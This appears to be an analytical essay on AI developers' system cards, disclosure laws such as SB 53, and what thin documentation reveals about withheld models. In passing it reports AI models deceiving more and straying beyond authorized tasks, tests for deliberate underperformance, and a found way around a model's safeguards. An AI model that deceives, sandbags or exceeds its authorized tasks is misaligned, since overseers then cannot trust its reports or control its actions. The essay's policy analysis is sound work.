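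The index is less complete for the latest models. A copy from 23 November has no card for Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released on 18 November, or for Gemini 4 Carbon, which it opened to selected users in late October. The only Gemini 4 card listed is Argon's, dated 13 October. An index can lag behind a release, and Google may have published cards for the other two elsewhere. But the Gemini 3 Pro card is dated the day that model launched, so Google can publish and list a card on time.

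### Update cards

Some documents look thin only because they update earlier ones. When OpenAI improves a model or adds a smaller version, it often publishes an update that refers readers to an earlier card for whatever has not changed. On 11 December 2025, OpenAI announced the GPT-5.2 card on a web page titled *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, which contained two short paragraphs and a link. OpenAI wrote that its approach to safety was "largely the same" as in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. A reader who mistook that page for the whole card could wrongly conclude that OpenAI had nearly stopped reporting.

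OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update from 6 August, shows that a page count can mislead. The last heading in its contents is on page 26, compared with 80 pages for the main card four weeks earlier. But OpenAI tested the new versions again for biology, chemistry and hacking, and describes those tests in about 13 pages. It ran them at the model's maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". It also introduced tests of how the models treat teenagers, and reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the previous ChatGPT model in simulated conversations about self-harm. The document was shorter mainly because OpenAI did not repeat its account of the safeguards, which it said were the same as in July.

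The August card's contents list has no section on alignment, although the July card has about 17 pages on it. Readers can rely on the July card for safeguards, because OpenAI states that they are the same. But OpenAI distinguishes the August models from the July ones, which stayed in use in its coding tool, Codex, so readers can't assume that the alignment results would also be the same. OpenAI may have thought alignment tests mattered less for a model that mostly chats than for one that works on its own.

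The GPT-6 family is spread over even more documents:

- On 3 September 2026 OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card.
- On 22 September it added an appendix to that card about two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.
- On 29 September it added another appendix, about "dots", a set of always-on agents that run on Astra.
- On 7 October it published OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update on both models.
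- On 26 October it documented GPT-6.1 Terra in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).
- On 29 October it issued an addendum about Luna.
- On 17 November it published a new full card, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

A reader who wanted to judge Luna at the end of October had to combine material published on four dates over eight weeks. This was not unusual, since in late November four of the eight latest entries on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page were updates or addenda.

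In the Astra card's change log, OpenAI also disclosed that it had corrected some health scores because it had set up the test wrongly, and had removed a chart comparing models to avoid confusion. A log like this is more useful than the single date in Google's index because readers can at least see that something was removed and ask why.

Anthropic relies on its earlier documents too, even in very long cards. The Fable 5 card describes much of the model's alignment risk in terms of changes from Mythos Preview, an earlier model, and refers readers to the Opus 4.6 card for descriptions of some tests of AI research skills. The Opus 5 card, from July 2026, bases its risk finding partly on the model being no more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed.

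This saves repetition, but small changes can add up. If each of ten successive models were 5% better than the last on some dangerous task, the tenth would be about 63% better than the model they started from, though no single update would have shown a large jump. Updates are safe to rely on only if the developer runs a full assessment from time to time. An update counts as thin here only if a result is missing from both the update and the cards it refers to.

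### California's SB 53

Until 2026, developers published these documents in the United States because they chose to or had promised to. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new model of that size or a substantially modified version of one.

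Every such report must include basic facts such as the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any restrictions on use. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model;
- the results of those assessments;
- how far outside evaluators were involved;
- the other steps it took for that model under its published safety framework.

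The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Developers may include the required disclosures in a system card or model card rather than publish a separate document.

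SB 53 sets a deadline, which the White House and Seoul pledges did not. If the law had applied in March 2025, Google probably could not have waited 22 days to publish the first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, assuming the model was above the size threshold. The law exempts access that a developer gives mainly to develop or evaluate a model, and Google called that release experimental, but the exemption would have been hard to claim for a release to hundreds of millions of free users.

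The law requires much less than the leading companies publish. A developer could probably comply in a few pages, because the law requires summaries but not sample questions, prompts, the number of attempts or scores for human experts. Most of the 319 pages on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were therefore voluntary, and a report's length still reflects the company's choices even where the law requires a report.

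SB 53 has different rules for models that stay inside the company. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The developer's published framework must explain how it manages the risks of internal use, but the developer need not publish a report on a particular model until it deploys that model. The state may therefore learn something about the risks of a much stronger in-house model without the public being told.

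OpenAI now writes briefly about internal use in its launch cards. The section in the Astra card is less than a page long and describes encrypting copies of the model, monitoring all of its tool use, and stopping internal work that did not meet the new rules. It does not give the date when employees began using Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, could report from the same section of the GPT-6.2 card only that OpenAI had used the models internally under controls similar to those for outside users.

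Developers may redact a published report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This is an improvement on the earlier pledges, under which a company could leave out a sensitive result without saying so. But a summary is selective, so a company can omit an individual score without redacting anything.

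The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

### New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code of Practice

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to closely follow California's SB 53, so a company that complies with SB 53 should need few changes to its launch documents. The main differences are that developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and that fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial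 Services will oversee the companies.

The European Union asks developers to disclose more to regulators than to the public. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

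Under that chapter, a developer sends the Commission's AI Office a detailed Model Report before it puts one of the most powerful models on the market. The report covers the risk assessments, the safeguards and the developer's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. It should include samples of the model's answers in tests, which outsiders almost never get to see, and describe how the developer uses the model to develop or evaluate other models. The developer publishes a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and it may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

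A thin public document in Europe may therefore accompany a detailed confidential one. Under the code, regulators could know the details that Stein-Perlman and the STREAM auditors found missing, such as the reasoning that connects a score to a conclusion, but outside readers can't check whether they do.

The one document that the AI Act itself requires every developer to publish is a summary of the content used to train the model. AIAL's *GPT-5.6 Luna*, an assessment from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, found a summary for Luna, the smallest of the three GPT-5.6 models, through one of OpenAI's help pages, but found none for Sol or Terra. OpenAI may have meant one summary to cover all three, or may have put the others somewhere harder to find. Either way, the gap concerns training data, so it is poor evidence about what Sol can do.

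### Alleged breaches and the meaning of omissions

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 concerned a model that did have a system card. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The group argued that because OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity, its framework required extra safeguards against the model acting on its own against human wishes, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous, said the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and maintained that it had complied.

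Critics could make this accusation because OpenAI had published the rating and its reasoning. Disclosing more under such a law gives a company's opponents more to use against it, so even a company with no hidden model has an incentive to write shorter and vaguer cards.

Another dispute concerned what counts as a separate model. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, a version of GPT-5.4 for especially hard problems, without its own card, and critics objected that the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover it. If Pro was the same model with more computing time for each answer, OpenAI could argue that it had not deployed a new or substantially modified model. But extra computing time can raise scores considerably, so a reader of the Thinking card might have underestimated what paying customers could do with Pro. OpenAI handled this better in the GPT-5.6 card, which showed how results changed with the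 amount of reasoning.

Before 2026, publishing any report on severe risks showed some willingness to be open. Now all the large developers must publish one, so cautious and secretive companies alike will do so. Omissions have become more telling, because leaving out a required result now carries a legal risk. If a card contained nothing on a danger that the company says in its framework that it tests for, there would be fewer innocent explanations than in 2025, since haste, for instance, would no longer be a good excuse.

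Two things limit this inference. First, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that the stricter rules cover, so a developer with something serious to hide might accept the risk. Second, outsiders often can't tell whether the law applies, because that depends on how much computing power went into training, a figure that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have generally withheld since GPT-4. If Google did release Gemini 4 Neon without a report, whether it broke the law depends on whether the model is above the computing threshold.

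## What a reader can infer when a developer publishes less

A test result may be missing from a launch document because it is embarrassing, dangerous or useful to a competitor, or because the developer never ran the test. Economists have studied how to interpret such omissions since the early 1980s, mostly for companies selling products or shares. Their basic theory implies that companies withhold poor results, and therefore that an omission suggests weakness. An omission would suggest hidden strength only if the strongest companies lost much more by publishing than other companies do.

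### Why silence usually suggests a poor result

Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) explained why a seller who can prove a product's quality gains little by staying silent. Suppose that firms sell products whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each firm knows its own product's quality and can either publish proof of it, at no cost, or stay silent, but it can't lie. Buyers know these rules and pay whatever they expect the product to be worth.

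If every firm stayed silent, buyers would expect average quality and pay 50. The best firm's product is worth 100, so it would publish rather than lose half of that, and so would every other firm above 50. The silent firms would then range from 0 to 50, and buyers who noticed this would pay only 25. Firms between 25 and 50 would then publish, lowering the average of the remaining silent firms to 12.5, and so on. Economists call this process unraveling, and it stops only when silence marks a firm as the worst in the market.

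On this theory, if a developer leaves a mathematics benchmark out of its model card, the model probably did badly on it. The omission would not suggest hidden mathematical ability, because the developer would have advertised that.

Dangerous capabilities are different because a high score can be bad news for the developer. A company that wants to release a model would like regulators and customers to believe that the model can't help anyone build a weapon. The companies with the lowest scores would then publish first, and readers would infer a high score from silence. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's deep research tool fit this pattern, since both companies published their most worrying hacking results weeks after launch, when the public could already use the products. The basic theory therefore gives a reason to suspect that a released model is more dangerous than its documents indicate,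 not that the company is withholding a better one.

### Disclosure costs and untested products

Real companies leave out a lot, so later economists dropped some of the assumptions behind unraveling. In 1983 Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure. Zhu calls it a "proprietary cost" in *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of slides on the model. It reduces the value of the firm's asset if the manager reveals what he knows. Investors in the model also pay less when they are uncertain, but the basic result doesn't depend on that.

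Suppose that publishing costs 20. A firm of quality t is indifferent between publishing and staying silent if t − 20, what it keeps after publishing, equals t/2, the average quality of the firms below it. This gives t = 40, so every firm above 40 publishes and every firm below 40 stays silent. Buyers still know that a silent firm is below average, but they can no longer tell whether its quality is 5 or 35.

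In 1985 Ronald Dye considered firms that may have nothing to disclose. Suppose that publishing is free again, but a quarter of the firms have never tested their products and buyers can't tell which ones. A firm with a bad result can now stay silent and pass for untested. The cut-off is about 33, and half of all firms are silent. Half of the silent firms are untested, with an average quality of 50, and the other half are hiding results that average about 17. Buyers therefore pay about 33 for a silent firm's product, which is what a firm at the cut-off would get by publishing.

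AI developers can withhold test results without being noticed, because outsiders don't know how many tests a company ran. Compulsory reporting makes this harder, because a company can no longer explain a missing result by saying it never ran the test.

### When the strongest firms stay silent

With either of these changes, a firm that knows it has an excellent product still publishes. The suspicion that thin system cards signal withheld capabilities makes sense only if publishing hurts the best firms more than others. Suppose a firm above 80 loses 60 by publishing, because rivals would copy it, while every other firm loses nothing.

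Even the best firm would then keep only 40 after publishing. If buyers pay more than 40 for a silent firm's product, all the firms above 80 prefer silence. They also raise the average quality of the silent group, so some weaker firms can now gain by joining it. The cut-off t for those weaker firms solves

(t²/2 + 20 × 90) / (t + 20) = t,

where the left side is the average quality of all silent firms. The answer is about 43. The silent firms are those below 43 and those above 80, and the firms in the middle publish.

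Before learning whether a firm has published, a buyer would put the chance that it is above 80 at 20%. If the firm is silent, the chance rises to about 32%. All the top firms are silent, but so are 54% of the others, which makes silence about 1.85 times as likely from a top firm as from any other (the likelihood ratio). Silence is therefore a weak clue, even in an example designed to favor the suspicious reader, and about two-thirds of the silent firms have below-average products.

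The next table compares the versions. A ratio below 1 means that silence makes a top firm less likely.

| Assumption | Silent firms | Chance that a silent firm is above 80 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing is free | Only the worst | 0% | 0 |
| Publishing costs 20 | Below 40 | 0% | 0 |
| Publishing is free, but a quarter of firms are untested | All untested firms, and tested firms below 33 | 10% | 0.44 |
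| Publishing costs 60 for firms above 80 and nothing for others | Below 43 and above 80 | 32% | 1.85 |
| Publishing costs 60 for firms above 80 and 20 for others | Below 66 and above 80 | 23% | 1.21 |

The last row shows that silence easily becomes a weaker clue. If ordinary firms also have some reason to keep quiet, more of them do, which makes the top firms harder to pick out.

The example in which ordinary firms disclose for free has another stable outcome. If buyers assume every silent firm is the worst in the market, they pay nothing for its product. A firm above 80 would keep more than 20 by publishing, so it publishes despite the cost, and silence again indicates poor quality. Strong firms stay silent only if buyers already think a silent firm might be strong.

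In all these versions, how much a thin document reveals depends heavily on how often developers publish one for reasons other than hiding something. The ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the share of developers with nothing to hide that publish thin documents anyway. If that share is half, a thin document can at most double the odds that a developer is hiding something. If it is a tenth, the odds could rise as much as tenfold.

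### How people read silence in experiments

Unraveling also requires readers to be suspicious enough of nondisclosure. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then had to act with or without it. The researchers also asked the players what they believed.

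Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, as the theory predicts for the early rounds of unraveling. But the unraveling was incomplete. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about what senders had withheld, at least when they did not get repeated feedback. Senders withheld bad results partly because they expected this. Their beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and the amount they withheld closely matched those beliefs.

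Suppose that in the first example half the buyers instead treat silence as no information and pay 50, while the other half reason correctly. A silent firm receives the average of the two prices. Every firm with quality below about 33 now stays silent, even though publishing is free. The silent firms' average quality is about 17, so the trusting buyers pay about three times what the products are worth on average.

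Feedback helped players in the laboratory experiment, but readers of system cards seldom get it because they rarely find out what a company left out. The experiment gives good reason to expect readers to be too trusting when a safety result is missing. It is less useful for judging the suspicion that a developer is hiding strong capabilities, because senders in the game had bad news to hide. A suspicious reader who assumes that a silent developer must have an extraordinary model may overestimate what the developer has, just as the trusting receivers overestimated what senders had.

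### Commercial secrecy, haste and minor models

OpenAI emphasized competition as its reason for withholding GPT-4's technical details. A company may worry that rivals will copy its methods, or just that they will learn how far ahead it is and hurry to catch up. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a rival who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its architecture. Outside testers who work for several developers could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

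These worries explain missing details about architecture and training well, but they explain missing test results less well, because a rival can't learn from a score how to achieve it. A rival can still learn that the result is achievable, and that information is most valuable when the developer is far ahead. Of the commercial reasons for secrecy, the wish to hide a lead comes closest to the 60-point cost in the example.

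Fear of lawsuits over training data also gives companies a reason to disclose less. Authors and publishers have sued developers for using their work without permission, and a full list of sources would make such cases easier to bring. The evidence that this has made launch documents thinner is mostly circumstantial. OpenAI did not give lawsuits as a reason for withholding GPT-4's training data, but a company worried about them would have good reason not to say so. Fear of these lawsuits might explain a missing list of training sources, but it gives developers no obvious reason to withhold capability results such as hacking scores.

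A tight release schedule can leave even a long system card, like Anthropic's for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with weak outside evidence. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate that model. Testers with only a few days are more likely to miss a dangerous ability. Longer evaluations let them design their own methods, fix mistakes and repeat tests, but also take up the developer's staff time and can interfere with the release schedule.

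Thin documents for minor models are easier to interpret. Charnock and colleagues suggest that basic access for outside testers might be enough when a developer makes a small update or releases a model that poses little risk, and they recommend deeper access for large jumps in capability. Developers appear to follow similar reasoning in what they write, as with GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's update cards. If developers save their effort for their strongest models, a thin card usually accompanies a weaker model. The card is weak evidence about whether the company has a stronger unreleased model, since companies release minor models whether or not they have one.

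### Hazardous details and the Frontier Model Forum's tiers

The only widely accepted reason to publish less as a model becomes more capable is that the information could help attackers. On 18 March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum proposed rules for deciding who should see the results of biological safety tests. The proposal, which it described as preliminary thinking among its member companies, sorted the information into three tiers.

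| Tier | Who may see it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, the general method, public benchmark results, the main findings and the study's limitations |
| 2 | Trusted researchers, government agencies and other developers | Full descriptions of the threat, detailed methods, interpretation of the results and ways of enhancing the model's performance |
| 3 | The developer and a few others who need it, such as evaluators or national security agencies | Specific weaknesses in the model, training data and private test sets |

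The second tier includes much of what auditors have found missing from system cards. Under the forum's rules, for example, detailed interpretation of the risk goes only to trusted experts, so some of those gaps may be due to policy rather than carelessness. The rules are convenient for the companies that helped write them, but they predate most of the documents that critics have faulted.

Elicitation is also in the second tier, although many experts the forum consulted wanted companies to publish it. As a compromise, the forum suggests that a developer could disclose how many hours it spent improving the model's performance, or general principles such as the use of tools. Either would help a reader judge whether a low score reflected a weak model or weak elicitation, without giving an attacker much help.

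The tiers also depend on the result. Some experts told the forum that a developer should disclose more when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check that claim. If a model has crossed a capability threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only a summary, such as the overall risk level. They may also delay publishing a weakness until they have fixed it, or for a set period such as 12 months.

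A developer that followed these rules would publish less detail about a dangerous model than about a harmless one. This is the clearest mechanism that would make documents thinner as capability rises. A document's length still wouldn't help much in finding a secret model, because the developer would publish the overall risk level, and readers could use that to judge whether the model is dangerous.

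Developers also don't seem to have cut their reports as far as the rules allow. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as high risk in biology and chemistry, yet its later card for GPT-5.6 had about 11 pages on tests in those fields. The danger of disclosure doesn't justify some omissions, such as the missing human scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to publish the scores of human participants in tests, because readers need them and they are unlikely to increase the risk.

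### Georgy Flyorov and the missing fission papers

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov correctly took a lack of publications as a sign of a secret weapons program. Two years earlier, he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered spontaneous fission, in which uranium nuclei split without a neutron hitting them. While a lieutenant in the Red Army, Flyorov looked through foreign scientific journals and found no new work on fission. According to the website Scientific Russia, the physicists who had worked on the subject had no new articles either. He concluded that the research had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to restart Soviet work, according to a review in The New York Review of Books.

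Weart's *Scientists with a secret* explains that scientists had created this silence themselves. In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, tried to persuade colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to stop publishing on chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, but he and his colleagues also feared that others would publish first and that they would lose credit and perhaps research funding. Much the same pressure makes withholding unravel in Grossman's and Milgrom's theory.

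After war began in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain withheld work on fission because publishing it had become more dangerous. American physicists kept publishing until June 1940, when *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley scientists about the element neptunium, an essential step toward plutonium. Other physicists protested, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin arranged for journals to send papers on fission to a committee, which let harmless ones be published and held back the rest.

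Szilard and his allies had already kept some of the most valuable results out of print. Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbed so few neutrons that it could work in a reactor. German scientists later measured this wrongly and abandoned carbon for deuterium, which they never got enough of. Louis Turner of Princeton had described a route to plutonium without realizing that it was the easiest way to a bomb. According to APS News (2024), *Physical Review* published the withheld papers only in 1946. Unusually, the scientists with the strongest results had the most to lose by publishing, like the firms above 80.

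But the silence began well before the United States decided to build a bomb. Breit's committee had no government members, and in April 1940 the official uranium committee was almost inactive. President Roosevelt approved exploring a bomb only in October 1941, the historian David Holloway explains in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview*. A reader who noticed the missing papers in late 1940 could have inferred that American physicists considered the subject dangerous, but it would have been too early to conclude that they were building a weapon.

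Germany and the Soviet Union show how the same silence can mislead. Flyorov suspected that the Germans were also working on a bomb, according to the Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026). They had a uranium project, which Holloway puts at about 1,000 people, but had essentially decided not to go ahead with a weapon. In 1941, the Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium. They did not publish the result because Germany invaded, and most Soviet nuclear research then stopped. An American who looked through Soviet journals in early 1942 would have found a gap like the one that alarmed Flyorov, but the reason was that the Soviets had hardly any nuclear program.

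Flyorov's letter also probably had little effect. The Linda Hall Library writes that Stalin promptly set up a bomb program. The museum's profile, *Georgy Flerov*, is more cautious, since it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. The Soviet government already had much better evidence. According to Holloway, a spy in London had passed it Britain's secret report on the bomb in October 1941, six months before Flyorov wrote. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap, and the government did nothing. Stalin ordered a research project in September 1942, after more intelligence arrived, this time about German work. *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* also says that research resumed because of intelligence about foreign programs.

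### Whether Flyorov's reasoning works for AI developers

Flyorov could draw his conclusion because physicists had been publishing eagerly about fission and then stopped. They earned credit by being first, so they would not normally have left good results unpublished. AI companies have no such common habit, and Google's cards are normally short. A reader could infer more if a company that had always reported hacking tests suddenly stopped.

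The gap was also confined to one subject and appeared in several countries at once, which paperwork delays or a busy editor could not have caused. Most thin launch documents lack this pattern. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, it left out everything from intended uses to safety results, which looks more like an unfinished document than an attempt to conceal one ability. A card that covered every usual subject except biology would fit the pattern better, particularly if the company's biology researchers had also stopped publishing.

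Flyorov's expertise also helped him infer from physicists' silence that a program existed, because he knew that fission was a promising subject and that they were unlikely to have lost interest in it. AI researchers are in a similar position, because they can test public models and estimate what the next ones will do. But they learn less from a thin card, because they would often expect a leading developer to have a newer model in-house whatever its latest card looked like. OpenAI, for example, finished training GPT-4 more than half a year before releasing it. Researchers want to know how strong the unreleased model is, which is much harder to infer from missing information.

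He also had fewer alternative explanations to rule out than a reader of a thin system card does. The most plausible was that physicists had moved to other war work, as many of his Soviet colleagues had. A developer might publish less to protect itself from competitors or lawsuits, to meet a deadline, to keep hazardous details private, or because the model is unimportant.

The closest parallel in AI is the disappearance of details about training compute and methods since GPT-4. Several leading companies have selectively withheld this information for years, and a reader can reasonably conclude that they consider it valuable. But they withhold it even for models that anyone can pay to use, so a reader can infer almost nothing from its absence about whether they have a stronger model that nobody outside the company can use.

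## Withheld models compared with what was published about them

Developers have openly withheld several strong models, and they usually published a lot about them. When Anthropic announced that most people would not get access to Claude Mythos Preview, it also published a system card of at least 245 pages. Across 14 launches and withheld models from 2019 to 2026, thin documents are less common where there is public evidence that the developer held back something stronger. But the sample is small, and reclassifying a few doubtful cases removes the difference.

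### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but released only a small version. It withheld the full version, which has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), because it feared people would use it for spam and other abuse. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full one on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

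In the meantime, anyone could read OpenAI's paper on GPT-2. It gave the sizes of all four versions, described their design and explained how OpenAI had collected 8 million web pages for training. Other researchers used this information to build a copy, spending about $50,000 on cloud computing, and released it in August. Publishing so much made GPT-2 hard to withhold, so a developer that is serious about restricting a model has a reason to disclose less about how the model was built.

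Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, called Anthropic's model the first since GPT-2 that a developer did not at first release for any public use, although the public could use the small GPT-2 immediately. He is right that the reasons differed. OpenAI did not know what effect GPT-2 would have on the world, and the model turned out to be harmless. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it found in tests that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. It gave the model only to partners that maintain important software, and only for security work. Anthropic's own policy on severe risks did not require the restriction.

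Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour alignment review, the first the company had held before wide internal use. Anthropic published the system card on 7 April, so for 42 days it was using a much stronger model than any it had told the public about.

In February 2026, Anthropic published a long system card for Opus 4.6. Later that month it issued a general risk report, apparently on the day its staff got access to Mythos. The strongest model discussed in the report was Opus 4.6. Anthropic's policy required a risk report to cover an in-house model only if the company had determined that the model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. In March, a reader who judged Anthropic by how much it published would have had no reason to suspect that it was withholding a model.

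Once Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it disclosed a great deal, including unflattering results. It concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said it held this view "with less confidence than for any prior model". The system card also covers tests of whether the model deliberately does badly on dangerous tasks. Only about seven pages cover hacking, the main reason Anthropic restricted the model, although the company published a separate technical post about it.

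### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Fable 5 for everyone and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to the security partners who already had Mythos Preview. Fable 5 passed requests about hacking, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic estimated that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also planned to give selected biologists the biology and chemistry abilities but not the hacking ones.

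Anthropic's system card describes the blocked abilities in detail. It states for each test whether Anthropic used Mythos 5, to measure what the model can do, or Fable 5, to measure what the public gets. Mythos 5 scored far above Opus 4.8 at developing ways to exploit software flaws, and modestly above Mythos Preview. Fable 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 because its safeguards kept handing the work to that model. Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with biological or chemical weapons. The card discloses the hidden safeguard on AI development as well.

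Three days after the launch, the US government banned both versions for people who were not US citizens, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*. Anthropic could not tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. The government reportedly acted because Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model search for software flaws. Anthropic called the method "narrow" and said it gave attackers no more help than other public models did. The government lifted the ban on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence. Anthropic was still correcting details in the model's system card on 25 June, while the public had no access to the model.

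### The GPT-5.6 preview and GPT-6 Cyber

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the US government. OpenAI said the government had asked it to start this way. The reason was reportedly concern about hacking, as with Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety reports that OpenAI publicly said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

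OpenAI published a detailed card on the first day of the preview, 13 days before the broad release, so people outside the preview could learn in detail what the models could do before they had access. It rated all three GPT-5.6 models high for hacking and for biological and chemical risk. It reported that Sol and Terra could find flaws and parts of attacks, but could not by themselves carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target. It also reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things the user had not asked for.

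OpenAI left the paragraph about the preview out of the introduction to the July card, so a reader who started there would not have learned that access was limited at first. A count of restricted releases based on the final documents could miss cases like this one.

Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that testers would get its advanced cybersecurity functions first, followed by users of a program called Daybreak Blue. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI said that a limited set of organizations would get the rest of the model that day and paying ChatGPT users within days. It also advertised a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to attack software. In November, OpenAI limited another model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026).

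OpenAI had a reason to publish the hacking score, since the score helps sell the restricted product. A developer that hid the ability completely could not sell it. Restricted releases are therefore likely to be better documented than models a company keeps for itself.

### Models without a system card of their own

Gemini 4 Carbon, one of the models missing from Google's index of cards, was publicly known. On 28 October 2026, when only selected users had access, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it first on its index of general ability, nine points above Gemini 4 Argon, Google's previous model. By 12 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Carbon, PYMNTS reported.

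OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a release planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The newspaper reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI did release a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and published an addendum on 26 October that included tests of deception and of respect for warnings. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 50 days after the report about the shelved model. Because GPT-6.1 Astra never launched, it needed no launch document, and readers had to rely on the press and on OpenAI's explanation.

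The public knew even less about the model behind a mathematical result in May 2026. The Decoder, a news site, reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. OpenAI had revealed one ability of a model that nobody outside the company could use. When OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, it wrote that the model had "already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics". If the May model was Astra or an early version of it, the public waited three to four months for it.

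### The argument for treating thin documents as a warning

The best argument for using thin documents to predict withheld capabilities is based on competition. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders write that rivals now push companies to release models soon after finishing them, but they expect this to change if one company pulls clearly ahead, for example because its models are speeding up its own research. That company could keep its best model in-house and sell weaker ones, or it might sell finished products, such as a research assistant, without making clear what the underlying model does. Buck and Anders therefore expect the leading company to become increasingly opaque when outsiders most need information.

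Buck and Anders do not propose using system cards to detect withheld models. But if they are right, a large lead would cause a developer both to withhold models and to disclose less, so a forecaster could treat thinner system cards as evidence of withholding. The best evidence would be a change in a single developer's disclosure habits, particularly if that developer was already ahead.

Three times, OpenAI launched a product without a system card while it had a stronger model it had not yet released, which gives some support to the idea that thin disclosure signals withheld capabilities. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched ChatGPT, based on a weaker model, that November. It introduced ChatGPT with a blog post and no system card, although such cards were not yet customary for language models. OpenAI also kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months, by Buck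 and Anders' count. During that period, it launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 but did not publish the system card until 8 August. In 2025, it launched deep research without a card while the public was still waiting for o3.

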